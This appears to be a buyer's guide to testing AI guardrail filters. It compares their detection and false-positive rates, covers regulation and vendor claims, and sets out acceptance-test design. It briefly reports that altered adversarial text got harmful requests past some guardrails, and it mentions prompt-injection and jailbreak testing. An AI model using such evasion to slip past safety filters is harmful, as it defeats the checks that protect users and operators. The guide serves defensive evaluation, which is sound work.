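The next table gives results for six of the 19 guardrails, all on their default settings. The false positive rates for finance are averages over the five documents.

| Guardrail | Finance: detection / false positives | Law: detection | GDPR: detection | Cybersecurity: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0% / 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 2% |
| OpenAI Moderation (newer model) | 9% / 0.1% | 5% | 11% | 47% |
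| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 53% / 12% | 33% | 36% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 2 (downloadable) | 83% / 74% | 87% | 60% | 86% |
| WildGuard (downloadable) | 77% / 0.5% | 64% | 90% | 86% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (downloadable) | 86% / 4% | 74% | 88% | 90% |

Azure flagged none of the 7,060 finance requests in Kang and colleagues' tests, harmful or legitimate, so its detection rates and false positive rates for finance were all zero. The paper reports the two measures in separate tables, and a reader who saw only the false positives would think the product had performed perfectly.

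The likely reason is that Azure's categories leave out fraud. To stop such requests, a customer would have to add a custom category, which the researchers didn't test. Azure's service also caught only 11% to 13% of the harmful social media items, although many of the social media policies cover hate, violence and sexual content, which Azure's categories do include.

Amazon's filters have a category for misconduct, including fraud, which probably explains much of their lead over Azure's. Their detection rate on the rules from FINRA's report still ranged from 29% for one type of misconduct to 100% for two others, though each of those two had ten or fewer requests that broke a rule.

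Amazon's product also blocked 12% of the legitimate finance requests. Those requests were all about subjects close to a prohibited one, so the rate would probably be lower for customers' everyday messages than for compliance staff's messages.

Amazon's product and Llama Guard 2 both had F1 scores of about 64% to 65% on finance, but F1 alone hides the difference between them. Llama Guard 2 caught more harmful requests but blocked 74% of the legitimate ones, so a bank couldn't use it. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B and the research model WildGuard, both free to download, did far better than any of the three cloud services. A larger model wasn't always better, as a larger version of Granite Guardian caught 74% of the harmful finance requests, compared with 86% for the smaller one.

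These results also apply only when attackers make no effort to get past the filter. The researchers added text meant to mislead the guardrails to harmful items that five of the best had all caught. In finance, the altered items got past the larger Granite Guardian 84% of the time and past WildGuard 4% of the time. A bank choosing between them would want to see results for both unaltered and altered items.

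The law test includes harmful requests, such as requests to forge evidence or make fraudulent court filings. Amazon's product missed two-thirds of the harmful requests, and Azure's missed nearly all of them. A law firm would also need to protect privileged documents. It can't rely on a text filter for this, because whether a document can be shared depends on who is asking and which case it belongs to.

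### How many identifiers stay in medical records

Researchers have studied the removal of personal data more thoroughly in medicine than in most fields, because hospitals have to strip names and numbers from records before sharing them for research. Commercial services that do this are usually separate products from the personal-data filters in guardrails, but both have to recognise many of the same details.

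*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's de-identification service on 3,650 records from a group of British public hospitals. The researchers were mostly at the University of Oxford and its hospitals. Clinicians marked every identifying word in the records, 17,496 in all, and Microsoft's service missed 5% of them. When the researchers compared clinicians with one another, the miss rate was 1.4%.

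| Type of identifier | Words in the records | Share missed by Microsoft's service |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 6,901 | 2.4% |
| Dates | 3,641 | 1.9% |
| Medical record numbers | 1,408 | 8.7% |
| Phone numbers | 334 | 2.8% |
| All identifiers | 17,496 | 5.0% |

The service had the highest F1 score of the nine systems in the study, and about 93% of what it removed was identifying information. But its weakest result in the table was for medical record numbers, which anyone with access to the hospital's systems can use to identify a patient directly.

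The result for names is weaker evidence about patients' names than it appears. All but 31 of the 6,901 words in names came from the names of health professionals, because the records were radiology and pathology reports, which seldom name the patient. A service could miss all 31 and still find 99.6% of the words. A hospital that wants to filter letters or chat messages should separately test how well a service finds patients' names.

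An average miss rate also doesn't show how many documents still identify someone. The Oxford records contain about five identifying words each. If a service missed 5% of them at random, about one record in five would still contain at least one, compared with about one in 15 at the clinicians' miss rate. The real shares are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same records.

*Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* shows that a research system left part of a name in 13 of 71 medicine side-effect reports that contained names. Experts judged that one of the 13 contained a direct identifier, two contained an indirect one, and the other ten wouldn't allow anyone to identify the person. A buyer should likewise count the documents that still contain personal data after redaction and have someone assess how serious each leak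 is.

### Local formats and the side effects of tuning

Kuo and colleagues also tested AnonCAT, a product that a hospital can train on its own records. As supplied, it found only 24% of phone numbers, because it didn't recognise the formats of the hospitals' internal extensions and pager numbers. After training on 365 local examples, it found 99%.

The same training cut the model's detection rate for names from 98% to 79%. The researchers suspect the model lost some of what it had learned earlier. A buyer who asks a seller to improve detection of one kind of identifier should therefore retest all the others before accepting the new version.

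General-purpose language models varied more from one type of record to another. An early 2024 version of GPT-4 had an F1 score of 95% on general pathology reports and 67% on reports on bone and joint X-rays. Llama 3, a small model from Meta, found 99% of identifiers when given five examples, but fewer than 8% of the words it removed were identifying. Another small model, Google's Gemma, added invented medical history to the records. Invented history could be more dangerous for a hospital than a missed phone number, so a test should also compare the redacted text with the original.

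### Sellers' tests of personal-data detection

*Can Zero-Shot Commercial API's Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text De-Identification?* (Kocaman, Santas and colleagues, 2025) compared four products on 48 clinical notes. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, whose product had the highest F1 score, 96%. Azure's service scored 91%, Amazon Comprehend Medical 83% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 79%.

The company's own software and models marked likely identifiers in the notes before its experts corrected the markings. If both the models and the experts overlooked an identifier, the test wouldn't count it as a miss. The paper also reports that Azure's service and the company's product both scored 99% when each type of word was weighted by how common it was. The wide lead appears only in other averages, so a buyer should ask for the miss rate for each type of identifier.

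The company's earlier comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (2023), gives separate results for each type of identifier in 100 notes. Amazon's service missed 10% of patients' names, Azure's 33% and Google's 58%, while the company's product missed 7%. Amazon's service found slightly more identification numbers than the company's product, a result that is easier to believe because it doesn't favour the tester.

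Azure's 33% in 2023 and its 2.4% in the Oxford study come from tests that differ too much to show whether it improved. The 2023 test used a different Microsoft service and counted patients' names, whereas nearly all the names in the Oxford study belonged to staff.

Kumar's test, which is closer to a chatbot's traffic, included 400 short messages, 215 of them with personal data such as email addresses and card numbers. Azure's filter missed 13.5% of those 215 and flagged none of the 185 clean ones. Staff at Kumar's employer, TrueFoundry, put the messages together.

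Kumar's method counts a message as caught if the filter reacts at all. Twenty-five of the messages contained several kinds of personal data, so a filter could mask an email address, leave a card number in place and still be counted as catching the message. A bank should check the text that comes out of the filter, because that is what reaches the model, the logs or the customer.

The bank also has to identify where masking would stop the service from working. If the filter removes an account number from a customer's payment request, the chatbot can't find the account. The bank could replace the number with a code before the text reaches the model, then have the payment system turn the code back into the number. It would then need to test that the payment system always restores the right number.

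### Checking answers against their sources

None of the results above covers groundedness checks, which compare an answer with a document. Kumar left hallucination detection out of the comparison, although TrueFoundry's gateway offers it. To test a groundedness check, a buyer needs examples that each include the question, the source text, the answer and a label from someone who knows the subject.

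The labels should cover each factual claim as well as the whole answer. If a hospital's chatbot writes ten sentences about a medicine, nine from the leaflet and one with an invented dose, a single score for the answer might be high because most of it matches the source. The hospital would want the check to stop that answer, so its test should include long answers with one serious error.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, as it is for rare harmful messages. If 300 of 10,000 answers are unsupported, a check that stops 200 of them and blocks no good answers is 99% accurate, but 100 unsupported answers reach patients.

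AWS advertises Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks as having "up to 99% verification accuracy". The figure is the company's own, and "up to" makes it a best case. A buyer should ask AWS what share of the test answers were wrong, how many of those the checks caught and how many correct answers they rejected.

The checks use formal logic, unlike a groundedness score. The customer supplies a document of rules, and the service turns it into logical statements. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into the same logic, and a separate program works out whether the answer follows from the rules.

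That last step is exact, but both translations can go wrong. Suppose a bank's document sets a $10 monthly fee for accounts with less than $500 but exempts students. If the service loses the exemption when it translates the document, it will approve every answer that tells a student with less than $500 to pay. The reasoning and the bank's logs would be correct each time, but the rule would be wrong. Someone who knows the policy therefore has to review the translated rules, and review them again whenever the document changes.

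The method suits rules with clear conditions, such as those on fees, eligibility and deadlines. It's less suited to the bank's ban on personal advice, because whether a sentence counts as personal advice depends on how a reader would understand it.

To test either kind of check, the buyer's experts can take correct answers and change one detail in each, such as an amount, a date or an exception. They should add real mistakes from the chatbot's trial period, because errors made on purpose may be easier to spot. Automated Reasoning checks can also report that they couldn't translate an answer clearly. The buyer should count those answers separately, since a seller could reach a high accuracy figure by leaving them out, and decide in advance whether customers will see them.

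## What certificates and vendor claims prove, and what regulators require

A bank that asks how well a vendor's filter works may receive certificates, audit reports and charts. Competent people produced many of these documents, but few are based on tests of whether the filter catches what it should.

| Document | Who issues it | What the issuer examines | Does anyone measure detection or false positives? |
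|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | How the company manages its AI work | No |
| SOC 2 Type II report | An accounting firm | Whether the company's controls worked over a period of months | No |
| FedRAMP authorisation | The US government, using an assessor's report | How secure a cloud service is | No |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An auditor, with outside testers | The safeguards around an AI agent | Attacks on the whole agent, not on the filter alone |
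| Table matching features to OWASP or NIST lists | Usually the seller | Which listed risks the features address | No |
| Analyst ranking | A research firm | Features, strategy and customers' opinions | Seldom |
| Red-team letter | A consultancy the seller hires | Whether its staff could break the product | Sometimes detection, seldom false positives |

### What each examiner looked at

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company that follows it sets an AI policy, makes named people responsible for AI, assesses risks, controls changes and audits itself. The certifier's auditor reads documents, interviews staff and samples records. The standard sets no minimum detection rate, so the auditor has no reason to run messages through the filter. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. It covers a set of activities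 rather than a version of a product, and it carries the date of an audit.

For a SOC 2 Type II report, an accounting firm tests whether the controls a company describes worked over a period, usually three to 12 months. A Type I report covers only their design on one date. The accountant might sample 25 software changes and find that a second engineer approved 24 of them. This is some evidence of the company's discipline, but it doesn't show whether the approved changes made the filter miss more attacks.

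Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add other subjects. One of these, "processing integrity", covers whether the system processes data completely and accurately enough to meet the vendor's own objectives. The accountant would check a detection rate only if the vendor had made it one of those objectives.

US federal agencies use FedRAMP to decide whether a cloud service is secure enough for government data. An assessor checks controls such as access, encryption and logging, and testers try to break into the service. A jailbreak that gets through the filter to the customer's model wouldn't count as a failure, because it isn't a break-in. An authorisation covers a defined list of services, so an agency should check that the list includes the guardrail feature as well as the cloud platform that hosts it.

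AIUC-1 comes closest to a performance test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which arranges insurance for AI agents, launched this standard in 2025. It calls for outside testers to test an agent at least quarterly for problems such as prompt attacks, harmful answers, invented facts and unsafe tool calls. The company has a reason to be strict, since insurance claims on badly tested agents would hurt its business.

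The testers examine an agent together with its model and permissions, so a good result may have little to do with the filter. A bank that uses the same filter with a different agent can't rely on that result. It should ask for the testers' report, which should include the version, the date and the number of attempts. It should also ask separately how many legitimate requests the agent refused.

Many sellers also supply a table that matches their features to a public list of risks. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of ten risks for applications built on language models, with prompt injection at the top. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Neither organisation certifies guardrail products against these documents. A seller can truthfully tick "prompt injection" even if its product catches only 5% of attacks.

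Such a table becomes useful when each row is linked to a test result. SecureIQLab has offered to match its tests to OWASP's list and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. If the laboratory publishes scores for each row, a buyer will be able to see how well a product performed on each item the vendor has ticked.

Analyst firms usually base their rankings on questionnaires, demonstrations and interviews with customers. A hospital can use these rankings to learn whether a product connects to its systems and whether support staff respond to calls. A high ranking may also reflect the seller's size or strategy. Because so many specialist companies are changing owners, even a ranking from early 2026 may describe a company that no longer exists in that form.

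A red-team letter summarises an attempt by hired specialists to break the product. Its phrase "no critical findings" could refer to the filter or to the website where customers change its settings. The full report may contain useful evidence, especially if the specialists adapted their attacks to what the product blocked. A buyer should check the report for the version and settings tested, the number of attempts, and the harmless messages included in the test. If the seller will show only the letter, it is little better as evidence than the seller's own claims.

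### What a management certificate is good for

Buyers still have good reason to ask for these certificates, because a test measures a product on one day and cloud sellers keep changing their products. Lakera Guard, for example, wrongly blocked far more of the same harmless messages in a 2026 test than in Palit and Woods's earlier one. A customer who noticed such a change would want to know who approved it, what tests the seller ran first and whether it warned customers.

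A company with a current ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or SOC 2 report is more likely to have those answers, because an outside auditor has looked for the records. The certificate also makes it more likely that someone will be responsible for the product after a takeover. A buyer can't learn either by sending test messages.

But a company could follow its process fully and still release a weak detector. It could assess the risk, record a 40% detection rate, have a manager accept it, and pass the audit. The certificate therefore helps a buyer shortlist sellers but is a poor way to choose between them. A start-up without one may have the better detector, in which case the buyer has to decide whether they can manage the extra risk of a less established company.

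### What US bank supervisors expect

None of the regimes described here, in banking, EU law, health care or federal purchasing, accepts owning a guardrail product as proof that a risk is under control. They differ in what they call for instead and in how binding it is.

For American banks, the main text on suppliers is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued in 2023. The agencies start from the principle that using a supplier "does not diminish" a bank's responsibility. A bank may review SOC reports and certificates, but the agencies suggest that it also consider whether their scope and results are relevant to the job the supplier will do. For example, a report on the security of a seller's data centre is relevant to the storage of customers' messages, but not to whether the filter stops personal investment advice.

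The agencies also suggest comparing a supplier's marketing with what it can do. If a supplier won't share information, the bank should record the gap, understand the risk and consider a remedy, such as finding other information, adding controls or choosing another supplier. If a supplier won't disclose a false positive rate, the bank could therefore record the refusal alongside its own measurement of the rate.

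The agencies published a proposal to replace this guidance on 11 September 2026. The public can comment until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 text still applies. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the new text would move examiners away from "check-the-box exercises" and towards material financial risks and breaches of law. Banks could make more use of work by consortiums, standards bodies and auditors, but they would stay liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities.

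### Is a guardrail product a "model"?

Bank regulators also issue guidance on model risk, the losses that can follow from a faulty calculation. They replaced their 2011 version in April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The guidance does not cover fixed rules with no such theory behind them, or generative and agentic AI.

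This definition could cover some parts of a guardrail product and not others. A trained classifier that gives each message a harm score looks like a model. The definition excludes a list of forbidden words, because it is a fixed rule, and a language model that writes a verdict, because it is generative AI. One product may use all three. The bulletin doesn't mention guardrails, so a bank should write down how it has classified each part and why.

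Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes sound practice for covered supplier models as understanding the model, monitoring it and analysing outcomes, which means comparing the model's decisions with what turned out to be right. For a filter, that means measuring missed attacks and wrong blocks in the bank's own traffic, and no certificate contains those measurements. The law firm adds that generative AI still falls under a bank's general duty to manage risk.

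The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. The agencies promise that departing from it won't lead to supervisory criticism, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

### What examiners may ask about AI

In November 2026, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence", which a recent executive order introduced for AI. The last of its six parts, assurance, concerns evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively", and includes testing, records, suppliers and internal audit. A certificate from the year of purchase would be weak evidence that a filter still works.

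The OCC ties the strength of controls to the harm a failure could cause, not to how advanced the technology is. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. A bank can apply the same reasoning to guardrails and ask for much more evidence when a filter will protect a payment agent than when it will protect a drafting tool.

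Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may have to cover both average performance and rare events that cause serious harm. A monthly chart of blocked messages shows only the average, so a bank would also need a record of each serious miss, its cause, and what staff changed afterwards. The framework is not binding on banks, but it suggests what an examiner may want to see.

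State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, September 2026). Their umbrella group has published the questions that examiners may ask about AI and the documents they may request. A state bank can go through the list with a seller before signing to find out which answers only the bank can supply.

Two federal bank supervisors, the OCC and the FDIC, adopted standards that focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Certificates will impress these examiners less than they once might have. Fewer examiners may also ask to see test results, which leaves the bank to decide whether to test.

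### A certificate for banks' suppliers

*Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), a draft term sheet from July, outlines a voluntary body that would set standards for banks' technology suppliers and run a certification programme. According to PYMNTS's *FDIC Mulls Standards Body to Streamline Bank-FinTech Oversight*, independent assessors would examine providers and individual products, and a public register would show whether each certificate was active, suspended or withdrawn. The body could suspend a certificate in an emergency.

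Banks would save effort, because hundreds of them now send similar questionnaires to the same suppliers. The trade group CBA (2026) supports certification for this reason, but warns against relying on "static documentation exercises alone". The register would be better than a badge that stays on a website after the facts have changed.

Under the plan, certification would supplement a bank's own judgement about whether a supplier is suitable. The possible standards include governance, cybersecurity and operational resilience, so a certified guardrail product could still be bad at detecting attacks. Certification would rule this out only if the body added a standard that tests detection and limits false positives.

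### DORA and the reliance on certificates

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since 17 January 2025. Unlike the American guidance, it is binding law. A financial firm stays fully responsible when it uses a technology supplier. The firm must keep a register of its contracts with such suppliers, report major incidents and, unless it is very small, test the systems behind its critical or important functions at least once a year.

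Under DORA's supplementary rules, a firm may use a supplier's certificates and audit reports for a critical function, but it must judge whether they are adequate and can't rely on them alone over time. If a guardrail product protects a payment agent that a bank has classed as critical, the bank should be able to show its own test results and what the agent does when the product is down.

In November 2025, EU supervisors named the European arms of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses among the critical suppliers they oversee directly. This status reflects how many financial firms depend on those companies, not the quality of their products, so a bank can't use it to judge their filters.

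### Which AI Act date applies

Some sellers' marketing still gives an old date for the EU's AI Act. In March 2026, SecureIQLab wrote on its website that "the EU AI Act deadline is August 2, 2026" and that organisations needed independent validation to verify compliance claims. At the time, August 2 was the date in the law for most high-risk systems.

The EU has since delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The amending regulation was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products, according to the legal news site ComplexDiscovery. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay first among eight changes for companies to deal with.

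August 2026 still matters for other duties. The EU's AI Office gained its full enforcement role then, and chatbot suppliers must now make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. A seller who mentions August 2026 may be right, but should be able to say which article of the Act began to apply then and why it concerns the buyer.

Many of the chatbots that buyers want to protect aren't high-risk. The high-risk list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, decide who gets public benefits or sort emergency patients by urgency. A chatbot that explains a bank's fees would normally not be on the list. The buyer should classify each use before paying for anything a seller says is necessary for compliance.

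The supplier of a high-risk system will have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions and make it resistant to manipulation. The organisation using the system will have to follow those instructions, assign people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. A guardrail product can help with the logs and with resistance to attacks. But the assessment covers the whole system, so the supplier would have to test the system with the guardrail in place.

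### Health privacy and federal purchasing

American hospitals have to follow HIPAA, the federal law on health privacy. Its security rule requires them to analyse the risks to electronic patient data, reduce those risks and evaluate their safeguards periodically. They also need a written agreement with any supplier that handles patient data for them. This includes the vendor of a cloud guardrail that reads patients' messages, even if the guardrail only removes names.

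Sellers sometimes describe a product as "HIPAA certified". The US health department doesn't endorse or recognise these certifications, which are private companies' opinions, and a hospital that buys a certified product keeps all its duties under HIPAA. The hospital would do better to ask for the report behind the certification and check whether the assessor examined the filter.

HIPAA sets a test for redacted records that a hospital wants to use as anonymous data. The hospital must either remove 18 types of identifier and know of nothing left that could identify the patient, or have an expert find that the risk of identification is very small. Microsoft's service missed 5% of identifying words in the Oxford study, so running it wouldn't prove that every record met the first condition. The hospital would need either a human check of a sample of the output or an expert's written finding.

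Federal agencies work under two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, one on using AI and one on buying it. The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it under realistic conditions and assess its effects in writing. The agency then has to monitor the system, provide human oversight and give people a way to challenge decisions.

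An agency that can't see inside a supplier's product can send it test questions and study the answers, which is how a buyer would test a guardrail anyway. FedRAMP authorisation covers the security of the cloud service and, on its own, gives an agency no evidence about detection. Agencies should also check for newer versions of both memoranda before inviting bids, because the executive order of autumn 2026 has already changed the government's AI terms.

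### A hallucination rate in Texas hospitals

Authorities have acted against several companies that couldn't support their claims about AI or automated detection. None of the four companies below sold guardrail products, but guardrail vendors make very similar claims in their marketing.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. According to Healthcare Dive, the company said the software's rate of "critical" hallucinations was below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones was below 1 in 100,000. The two limits are equal, so without definitions a hospital couldn't tell how critical errors differed from severe ones. At least four large Texas hospitals used the product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

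The Texas attorney general investigated and in September 2024 called the figures "likely inaccurate", but didn't publish a rate of his own. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately. The public record therefore doesn't establish the true rate.

Such a claim is hard to support. To be 95% confident that the severe error rate is below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working for a year. The company had produced 5.4 million summaries by then, which was enough for such a check. If its rate was one in 100,000, about 54 of those summaries contained a severe error. A guardrail seller who advertises a comparable miss rate should be able to say who did the checking.

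Pieces paid no money under its five-year settlement with the Texas attorney general. Among other terms, the company must clearly define in its advertising any measure it uses, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. It can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its measures, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. A buyer can ask any seller for both clear definitions and an outside audit.

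### Three cases from the Federal Trade Commission

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, according to a complaint that the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, announced in April 2025. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

The FTC alleged that the company had trained or tuned the tool to classify only academic writing, while telling customers that it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The tool may have done well on essays, but the company sold it for all kinds of writing. Llama Guard 3 similarly scored lower on Bloomberg's test than on its developer's, though there is no suggestion of deceit in that case.

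The final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the case and send the FTC a compliance report each year for four years. Lawyers still have to work out what counts as sufficient evidence. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects it to include details of how the company trained and tested the model. The timing requirement is useful to buyers because a seller who advertises a detection rate should already have the evidence and shouldn't need weeks to provide it.

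accessiBe claimed that its AI tool could make any website comply with the international guidelines on access for disabled people. The FTC alleged that the tool failed on basic parts of web pages, such as menus, headings and tables, and that the company had presented articles and reviews as independent opinions without disclosing its connections to the reviewers. In 2025, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million, to stop making compliance claims without evidence and to disclose its connections to people who endorse it.

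A seller who promises that a guardrail will make a chatbot "AI Act compliant" is making a similar claim. Compliance depends on what the chatbot does, who uses it and how the organisation oversees it, none of which the seller controls.

Evolv, which sells security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals, claimed that its AI could detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects such as laptops. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that scanners in schools had missed weapons and had flagged ordinary belongings. In one case, a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. Staff then raised the sensitivity, and, according to the complaint, about half of the resulting checks were false alarms.

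The school had discovered the effect of moving a threshold, which the company could have disclosed before the sale. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims about what its scanners detect, how often they raise false alarms and how much labour they save. It also had to let certain schools cancel their contracts. This may have helped the schools more than a fine would have, since a long contract can leave a customer stuck with a product that doesn't work.

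These cases took months or years, and each order binds only the company it names. A bank that relies on the FTC to stop false claims will have bought the product long before the agency acts.

### Telling assurance from compliance theatre

Compliance theatre means documents or controls that appear to meet a duty without evidence that the risk has fallen. A buyer can usually recognise it by asking for the document that supports the one they were shown.

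| Ask the seller for | A sign of assurance | A sign of theatre |
|---|---|---|
| The scope statement of the certificate | It covers the guardrail service | It covers only the parent company or another product |
| The full SOC 2 report | It lists failed controls and what the customer must do | The seller sends a badge or a one-page summary |
| The test behind one row of the OWASP or NIST table, which the buyer picks | A dated result with counts | A link to a product page |
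| The counts behind an advertised percentage | Missed attacks and wrong blocks, with version and settings | The same percentage in a longer document |
| The agreement with the outside tester | The tester can publish a bad result | The seller can hold it back |
| The list of changes since the last test | A new test after each change to the detector | "We improve continuously" |
| The record of a release that failed its test | Staff delayed or reversed the release | No release has ever failed |
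| The legal source for "the law requires this" | An article and its current date | A deadline that has moved |

Buyers may need to sign a confidentiality agreement to see some of these documents, and sellers have good reasons not to hand out lists of working attacks. Sellers can still provide counts, dates and settings. The agreement with the tester should also cover later payments, because a laboratory such as SecureIQLab can pay for a test itself and then sell the right to advertise the result.

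The record of a failed release is probably the hardest document for a company to produce just to impress buyers. Any company that tests its detector seriously will sometimes find that a new version is worse than the old one. If nobody there can remember this happening, the tests may be too easy, or the company may ignore the results when deciding what to release.

Buyers can also show their own supervisors evidence that looks reassuring but doesn't establish that a guardrail works. NSS Labs describes guardrail products as controls that, among other things, "produce audit evidence". A log with a million entries proves that a filter ran a million times, but a filter that missed every attack could produce a log just as long. An internal auditor should ask for a sample of allowed messages that staff have checked by hand, because any attacks the filter missed are among the messages it allowed.

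The auditor should also ask for the product's current settings and for the last decision someone made because of its alerts. Google recommends starting Model Armor in inspect-only mode, which logs problems without blocking them. A bank that forgot to change this setting would still have a contract, a certificate and a full log.

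## Running an acceptance test and writing it into the contract

An acceptance test is a trial a product must pass before the customer commits to it. Published scores help a bank draw up a shortlist, but they come from tests on other people's messages. In August 2026, NIST released a draft framework to help organisations build their own AI evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

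Suppose a bank wants a guardrail product for a customer assistant that explains fees, shows balances and makes transfers. The bank should write down its pass marks before it sees any test results. Otherwise, staff who already like one product may choose marks that product meets.

### Rules that two people would apply alike

The bank's policy might forbid the assistant to "disclose sensitive information". Employees could disagree about whether that includes a customer's own account number, and then they couldn't tell whether a filter was right to block it. The bank needs rules that two people would apply the same way.

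| Rule | Where it applies | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| An answer shows at most the last four digits of an account number | Answer | The product masks the rest |
| Text in an uploaded file never changes the assistant's instructions | Uploaded file | The product rejects the file |
| A threat against staff goes to a person | Customer's message | The product hands over the chat |
| Money goes only to recipients the customer has approved | Tool call | The payment system cancels the transfer |

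Each rule also needs a few examples that break it and a few that nearly break it. The payment system has to enforce the rule on transfers, so the bank should test that rule on the whole system and not count failures against the filter.

### Three sets of messages

The bank collects three sets:

- 4,000 ordinary harmless messages, drawn at random from its existing chat logs. A random sample keeps the real mix of subjects, languages and spelling mistakes.
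- 400 borderline messages that are harmless but look suspicious, such as a customer quoting a scam text to ask if it is real.
- 200 harmful cases, taken from past incidents and written by staff, with a few well-known public attacks. Some should be hidden in files.

Before anyone uses the real messages, the bank replaces names and account numbers with invented ones in the same format. Replacing them with a label such as "[NAME]" would leave the personal-data filter with nothing to detect.

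Two compliance officers then label the 600 borderline and harmful messages separately, without seeing each other's labels or any product's verdict. Suppose they both call 180 harmful and 384 harmless, and disagree about 36. They agree on 94% of the messages, but because each calls about a third of them harmful, they would agree on about 56% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

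Here kappa is 0.38 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The bank should pay more attention to the 36 disagreements than to kappa. If most of them concern one rule, the bank should rewrite that rule and label the messages again. A third person can settle the remaining disagreements. Wrong labels limit the score a product can reach. If 10 of the 200 "harmful" messages are really harmless, a perfect product will appear to catch only 95%.

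One person can read all 4,000 ordinary messages and remove any real attacks. After the test, a second person checks every message that a product blocked, mixed with an equal number that it allowed, so that the product's verdict doesn't influence their label.

A language model could label messages faster, but its mistakes may be biased in one direction, and more data then makes a wrong result look more certain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) showed that significance tests on a model's raw scores produce false findings even when the model agrees well with people. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

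Arawjo's remedy is to have people label a random sample and use their labels to correct the model's result. Suppose a model labels 2,000 of the assistant's answers and finds that 6% break a rule. In a random sample of 200 of those answers, the model flags 5% and people flag 8%. The simplest correction adds the three-point difference to the 6%, giving 9%. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, also widens the margin of error to account for the correction, and gives no result if people have labelled fewer than 15 items.

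### Sealing the set and fixing the settings

The seller's engineers can have a separate practice set of about 100 messages, but they shouldn't see the test messages. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* likewise tests models on blind data in a closed environment.

With a cloud product, the test messages still pass through the seller's servers. The trial agreement should therefore forbid the seller from tuning the product on them, and the bank should replace perhaps a quarter of the messages before each retest.

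The bank also records the product's version and region, every active filter and its setting, the text of each custom rule, and the time limit for a check. Some cloud sellers can't freeze a version. In that case, the bank can run the practice messages on the first and last day of the test. If many verdicts differ, the product may have changed in between, and the bank should find out why before it trusts the results.

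Before the full test, SecureIQLab runs a "smoke test" with a few simple cases to check that the product intercepts traffic and writes logs. Ten plainly harmful messages and ten harmless ones would be enough to catch a faulty connection, which could otherwise look like a very lenient filter.

EvalHub, a free open-source tool, can automate the test run for some products. Red Hat used it in *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) to test two configurations of NeMo Guardrails. The user supplies a table with one column of messages and one of labels, and specifies which labels mean a message should be blocked.

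| Configuration | Detection rate | False positive rate | p50 delay | p95 delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of patterns | 17% | 3% | 14 ms | 21 ms |
| Small trained classifier | 82% | 2% | 45 ms | 294 ms |

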